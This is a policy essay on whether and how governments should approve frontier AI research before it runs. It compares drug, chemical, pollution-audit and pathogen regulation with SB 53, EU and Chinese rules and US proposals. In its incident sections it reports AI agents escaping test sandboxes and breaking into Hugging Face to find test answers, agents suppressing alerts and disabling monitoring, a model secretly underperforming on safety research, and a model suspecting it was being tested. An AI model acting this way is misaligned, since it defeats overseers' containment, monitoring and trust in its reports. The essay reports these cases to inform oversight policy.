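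A 90-day review would be long for frontier AI even if the regulator kept to it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for less than half that time before the company announced it. Slow approval would therefore have a large effect on the pace of AI research, whatever standard the regulator applied. The EPA's method of prediction would also be less reliable for AI, because a developer can change what a model can do by training it further after the review, whereas a chemical's structure stays the same.

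### Who pays the auditor

A regulator short of staff could ask outside auditors to check developers' claims. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have an annual audit. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in water and air, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. The official penalties for cheating were severe, but factories could buy a report for as little as $200. This was less than an honest audit would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and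 barely read them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
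- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more than those whose readings did not.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of those factories too, without warning the auditors. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit were:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements | Difference |
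|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest firms. But because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though other things could have changed that year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements, for example, would just give auditors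 more money for the same false reports.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 50% above the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report, so only they cleaned up. More accurate audits of AI developers would likewise change little unless a bad report had consequences.

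The size of the effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might learn to bribe the engineers who repeated the measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

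The central fund and random assignment of auditors used in Gujarat would be easy to copy for AI, but the repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same pipes again, usually within two weeks, and compared the results with a legal limit. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and a developer may have changed the model within two weeks. Random assignment also works better with many auditors. More than 30 firms audited factories in Gujarat each year, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so each evaluator would repeatedly be assigned to the same few developers.

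### Approval before dangerous pathogen experiments

Drug, chemical and pollution regulators deal mainly with products and factories. Research on dangerous pathogens is closer to confidential AI research, because a laboratory accident could harm people not involved in the work. The US government has tried several ways of reviewing pathogen experiments before they start.

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. A 2017 policy, known as P3CO, replaced the pause with case-by-case review of proposals. A broader 2024 policy relied mainly on lists of pathogens. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to stop "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a biological agent harmful new properties, and to write new rules.

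Those rules came out in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that they replace the earlier policies and cover any biological agent, whether or not it is on a list. They ban federal funding for any experiment that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

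The rules also create a category of "potential" dangerous research, which researchers may do if an independent body reviews it first. The same seven outcomes define both categories, as Fleetwood points out in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, a hostile commentary that quotes the rules at length. A banned experiment has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, while a potentially dangerous experiment "could potentially" do so.

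The quoted definitions don't give a numerical threshold for a substantial risk. If a laboratory thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus spread more easily, one reviewer could ban the experiment and another could allow it. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund.

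More precise wording would solve only part of the problem. The political scientist Roger Pielke wrote in an account of an earlier symposium on regulating risky pathogen research that researchers who work with such viruses do not always agree about which experiments are dangerous. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the symposium that the risks of some research are unknown beforehand and may be unknowable. Pielke notes that scientists would not need to do an experiment if they could predict its result.

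The first person to judge an experiment is usually the scientist who wants to run it. Institutions that receive federal money must now examine all their life sciences research for these risks. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) observes that the rules make the lead researcher responsible, and he approves because the researcher knows the work best. Relying on the researcher is also a weakness if the researcher wants to avoid a review. The penalties for breaking the rules include loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability for false claims to the government.

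Private research is mostly outside this system because the main sanction is the loss of federal money, although institutions that take such money must also monitor some of their privately funded work. Separate registration and inspection rules apply to holders of certain pathogens, regardless of who funds the work. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately, so a research approval rule for AI would need a legal basis other than funding conditions.

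The new rules also mostly exempt work done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents. They apply once someone makes an agent that meets the definition. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. The exemption makes sense if the danger begins when a physical agent exists, since a computer model of a pathogen cannot escape and infect anyone. An AI model, however, can break into other computers while it is still being trained.

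Pielke proposes approving the riskiest research only if the laboratory shows a clear path to benefits, shows that no safer method would give the same knowledge, registers the experiment and its location publicly in advance, and carries insurance for perhaps the first $500 billion of damage. The insurer would then have a financial reason to investigate the risk, independently of scientists and government. But a requirement that large could amount to a ban for many laboratories, because insurers might refuse to cover them at any price.

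### How closely each case resembles AI

| | Can the research itself harm outsiders? | Are there standard tests? | Can the regulator check for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Rarely; the main risk is to trial volunteers | Yes | Yes, it receives all trial results |
| New chemicals | Rarely | Yes, but companies seldom ran them | Partly; it relies on companies' data and forecasts |
| Factory pollution | Not research, but operating the factory does harm | Yes | Yes, by repeating measurements |
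| Pathogens | Yes | No | Partly; it relies heavily on researchers and institutions |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Few | Very little for internal models |

Frontier AI looks most like pathogen research, but the best evidence that rules improve honesty comes from drug and pollution regulation. In both cases, researchers could compare what a company or auditor reported with a more reliable record. The pathogen rules allow no such comparison because they applied to all federally funded laboratories at once, and pandemics are too rare to measure how many the reviews prevented.

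Parts of AI testing are closer to the Gujarat case than the table suggests. A second evaluator can repeat a test of whether a finished model refuses dangerous requests or can break into a practice network, as long as the developer keeps the version the first evaluator tested. A regulator could pay evaluators from a common fund and check a random share of their results without waiting for better science. But for a planned training run, the regulator would be like a pathogen reviewer, judging an experiment from a description written by the people who want to do it.

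## What governments have learned from AI developers so far

Most of what governments know about unreleased AI models comes from documents the developers wrote. California began requiring some of these documents in 2026, and the US government got early access to several finished models. The accidents that summer were the first real test of whether officials learn what they need to know under such rules.

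### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires only disclosure. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

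Large developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. This requirement comes closer than any other part of the law to covering confidential research. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES reporting page, quotes the law's requirement for "a summary of any assessment" every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The state therefore receives the developer's conclusions but not the test results behind them.

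The public does not see the incident reports or the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The office will start publishing anonymised annual totals of incidents in 2027, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported.

Outsiders can at least compare a published framework with what the company does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by not following its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. The attorney general's office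 said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the $10 billion assumed in an earlier example as the value of permission to release a model.

If a company can be fined only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise little. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and keeps it separate from its older Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. In a list of criticisms discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

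At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Many people had expected the law to cover this kind of event. But its definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. Its rule on models that deceive their developers excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's models had escaped during a test of their hacking ability. At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

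California got more information by other means. The attorney general opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, and sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Even after the subpoena, the state argued that the true extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been open about them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also conducting an industry-wide inquiry, and the attorneys general of 15 states had requested information, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues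 subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach behind SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose how well they work, and the state checks. So far the state has trusted companies much more than it has checked them. The few people able to do the checking also move between government and the companies. By the time the study came out, one co-author had joined the state office that receives the companies' reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers had joined OpenAI.

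Officials had to say publicly that SB 53 didn't require the hack to be reported, which exposed a gap in the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

### New York, the European Union and China

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state had learned nothing from it by the end of 2026. Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on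 AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and gives the regulator more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

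The regulator at least learns from the early notice that the model exists. But a computing threshold is a rough guide to danger, and De Mooy points out that later training can make a model dangerous with little computing power.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, it could start using these powers on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission could check a developer's claims in a way that California's emergency office can't, but four months is too short a record to judge whether it will. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Commission's strongest powers apply to released models.

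China comes closest to release approval. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Although this is called a filing, a service can't lawfully open to the public without completing it. Companies know many of the requirements in advance. The accompanying technical standard, for instance, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

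With a published pass mark, developers know which tests are worth running, and officials can repeat the tests on the finished service. But these tests mainly cover a model's answers to users, including on political subjects. They would reveal little about whether the model might break out of a training environment, and the measures don't apply to research that a company keeps from the public.

### Government access to models in the United States

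On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of up to thirty days for advanced models before their release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the dates of later developments.

Anthropic developed Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a public version called Fable 5 with extra safeguards. It gave the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Within days of Fable 5's release, there were reports that users could bypass the safeguards and use the model to find ways to attack computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The government had never used export controls to cut off foreign access to a frontier model.

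Anthropic had no way to separate US citizens from everyone else, so it disabled both models worldwide. On June 26 the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not challenge the directive in court. One of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

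The government then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI agreed, and the restricted period lasted two weeks. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had access in the summer, with no published criteria for choosing them.

Participation in these reviews was voluntary, but after June 12 every developer knew what the government could do to a model it disliked. Unlike a disclosure requirement, a voluntary review backed by a threat doesn't assure developers that they may go ahead. It also lacks the published standard and clear way to appeal that formal approval provides.

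Whether such a threat leads developers to cooperate depends on how much cooperating reduces their risk of a shutdown. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each day it delays a launch and 3 units for each day of shutdown after launch, because customers already depend on the model. It would then lose 14 units from a two-week delay and 57 from a 19-day shutdown, so it gains from waiting only if that lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than about 25 percentage points. Anthropic had cooperated before its launch, and its model was shut down anyway. If other developers conclude that cooperation offers little protection, they have less reason to show the government more than they have to.

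The reviews let officials test the model themselves, which was better than relying on a written summary. Yet the preview of Anthropic's model did not prevent the June 12 reversal. Officials may have missed the weakness in the safeguards, or known about it and changed their minds once it became public. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the process is secret.

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review models that could help hackers, but she objects to the procedure. The US has long published measurable thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She argues that AI rules could do the same, and that a model should go ahead when the review period ends unless the government gives a legal reason to stop it. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Shortly after the executive order, it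 reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. Officials may have learned a good deal from these reviews, but independent researchers and other governments have not.

In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed another agreement at the White House. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls" but is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

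| Rule | What the government receives | How it can check | Work before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Investigations and subpoenas | Partly covered |
| EU AI Act | Notice of large models, documents and incident reports | Demands for documents and its own tests | Mostly excluded |
| China's filing rules | Security assessments of public services | Its own tests before launch | Excluded |
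| US voluntary reviews | Early access to finished models | Its own tests before launch | Not covered |

The US reviews and the Chinese filing rules influence model releases most directly. Officials would not have learned through either about a model still in training or testing, the stages at which the most serious known accidents of 2026 happened.

### How outsiders learned of accidents during research

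Developers revealed many of these accidents themselves, though not always first:

| Incident in 2026 | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website in May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later |
| An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub | OpenAI announced it on July 20 |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16; OpenAI identified its own models on July 21 |
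| OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on the websites of two US government agencies | OpenAI disclosed it in September, after reviewing past activity |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet on September 20 | OpenAI announced it and paused training |

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own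 test, so a law requiring OpenAI to report immediately whatever it knew would have produced no report during those days.

The first accounts also understated the attack, suggesting that it involved one or two agents. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour, and they found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised.

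OpenAI set the limits of this review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it covered July 7 to 13, while Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Either way, it left out May, when OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity. The reviewers also agreed not to examine OpenAI's security failures, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. They described in detail what the AI models did, but the public still doesn't know when the company first had reason to stop the work. That date would be among the most important facts for a regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI with another training run.

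The September 20 incident is even more relevant to research approval, because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security and written a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough to continue. A model was practising searches without internet access. When it couldn't find an answer, it began to probe the network restrictions. It eventually reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent 18 more requests for help with its task. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported.

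OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. A regulator reviewing it in August would have read an argument made in good faith but based on a false premise. OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and most of their tool use, until October 1.

OpenAI found the extent of the problem by attacking its own systems. After the July break-in, it had kept a few connections open for services such as logging. When it had AI agents look for weaknesses in these services, they found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The results of such an attack would be more useful to an official with limited time than a longer safety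 case, especially if someone other than the developer carried it out.

Interpretations of an accident can be as unreliable as predictions. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals. It later retreated from that view and, in its September assessment, judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The explanation had changed much more than the facts of the break-ins, so regulators have reason to ask for logs as well as conclusions.

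### What a reviewer with confidential access found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has probably seen more of the developers' internal evidence than any other outside group that publishes its findings. It takes no payment from AI companies for its reviews, but they give it free use of their models, and it depends on them for access. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

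In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore doesn't have to guess whether the deletions hide bad news. If such statements became normal, a report without one would look suspicious.

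Another review that year led to changes in a developer's report. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that automating AI research with its models created little catastrophic risk, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version of the report.

In its next risk report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's review of the misalignment section, published on October 20, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but for a different reason. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling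 out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the published report could have reached the right rating but misjudged why the risk was low. A rating that depends on good monitoring may hold for the next model, while one that depends on the current model's limited capabilities may be out of date as soon as a stronger model exists.

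What governments have learned could go out of date quickly. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October, interviewed its employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's deletions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

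Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The racing model described earlier supports keeping such details from close competitors, but not from a regulator. METR saw them because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access, and SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to show them to California.

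These reviews are the best available evidence that confidential access changes what outsiders believe. They cover only companies that agreed to give a reviewer access, so they are probably weak evidence about companies that refused.

### When the developer doesn't know either

Access to a developer's files helps a regulator only if the files contain the information it needs. While preparing its August report, Anthropic discovered a gap in one of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's best tests of whether AI could automate research had also stopped being useful, because the models' scores had reached the top of the scale. A regulator who asked about either subject earlier in the year might have received an honest but mistaken answer.

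A model's behaviour can also mislead its developer. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. Researchers gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was improving AI capabilities and about 10% when it was safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

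The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities. But a regulator that uses an AI model to help test other models could get worse tests than it realises. The gap also appeared between one generation and the next, so the older model's good behaviour would have been a poor guide to the new model's.

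A good test result is also harder to interpret if the model considered that it might be in a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result.

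In the earlier example of 100 training runs, a pass raised the chance of safety from 80% to 92%. Suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do. They would then pass 65% of the time instead of 30%, and a pass would leave only an 85% chance that the run is safe, which is below the 90% standard. A regulator that didn't know about the problem would keep approving every run that passed, and so would an honest developer using the same test.

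Developers often try to deal with this by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, which may reveal an intention to cheat. They call a model more monitorable if its reasoning and actions make such problems easier to detect. Monitoring helps only while the reasoning is honest and the monitors are running. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. California later cited this disclosure in its lawsuit.

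### Transparency scores and missing incidents

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, released by independent researchers in December 2025, scored companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers had added harder questions and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

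The index measures what companies publish, so a company could score well while telling regulators nothing about its unreleased models. The scores also do not measure whether companies keep their promises. According to KQED, a separate assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

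It is hard to tell how much the new laws contributed to the many disclosures of 2026, because SB 53 began to apply to all the large developers on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Over the following months, their models became more capable, monitoring expanded, a victim published evidence of an attack, and prosecutors started asking questions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which brings its own disclosure duties. Any of these could have made companies more open. The laws may also have changed what developers test or report in ways the public cannot see.

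A developer's silence is even harder to interpret. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks. Its earlier silence could have meant that nothing had happened, that it hadn't looked, or that it had chosen not to say.

California's lawsuit refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and a count like that depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, detects 80 and discloses them all. A second has 200, detects 40 and discloses 20. The second developer would look four times safer in the public record, although it had twice as many incidents. A regulator that judged developers by that record would punish the one with better monitoring.

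## Putting approval before research: proposals, law and enforcement

At the end of 2026, frontier developers in the United States still didn't need permission to start a training run. Several members of Congress and some developers wanted stronger rules. Their proposals differed on which stage of the work the government could stop and who would decide.

### What each proposal would control

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three plans for a federal law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI. They would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

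Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company could still train a model and use it internally without approval.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after drafting a wider package of AI bills with Representative Lori Trahan. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide oversight of both "development and deployment", according to its opening lines. But Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with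 narrowed preemption* that the emergency orders the July version would allow apply to deployment. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier in AI development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would affect training itself, though developers would not need permission for each project. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so a law passed in early 2027 would have little effect before the second half of 2028.

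Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their bill would outlaw AI that exceeds human capabilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. This would stop research more directly than any approval rule, but it would give developers no reason to produce good evidence, because evidence could not win them permission.

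Anthropic has privately pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of catastrophe. The bill uses the threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would still have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could halt development, deployment or internal use.

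This draft makes permission the default. In the first example of 100 training runs, the regulator would refuse an untested run, which had a 20% chance of being dangerous. A judge who stops runs only when danger is more likely than not would allow it, and would stop only a run that had failed the test. Anthropic's draft relies on outside evaluators to find the danger. They would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A similar arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

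On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main points. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". The government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

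| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop the work | Does it reach research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Commerce Department | No, release only |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Revision of a House bill | Commerce Department | Mainly through disclosure |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Department | Yes, through evaluators and limits on growth |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Introduced in September | Congress, by banning it in advance | Yes, as a ban |
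| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | A federal judge | Very little |
| Amodei's outline | Blog post | The government | Yes, before training and internal use |

Other groups have stated positions without writing a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in a September letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before they are deployed, internally or externally. OpenAI's June blueprint would turn existing state laws into federal law, bar states from adding to them and strengthen the government's AI testing body, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Broad proposals also predate the 2026 accidents. For example, thezvi's *RTFB* examined a 2024 model law that combined monitoring of AI hardware with criminal penalties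 and emergency powers.

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him. The White House has meanwhile tightened its own demands, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

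### Reasons to require approval before research

A release rule cannot prevent damage that happens before release, as in the break-ins of 2026. A sceptic could answer that better containment would prevent the same damage without a permit. OpenAI's September escape also happened despite a written safety case that a government reviewer might well have accepted. That is a good argument against reviewing documents alone, but a weaker one against a reviewer who can require outsiders to attack the containment system before the run starts.

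The risk of theft is another reason to require approval before research. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. A stolen AI model works as well for the thief as for its developer, even if the developer had decided never to release it. But a government could require strong security at every company that trains large models without having to judge each project. The threat of theft is therefore a stronger argument for licensing companies or data centres than for approving individual experiments.

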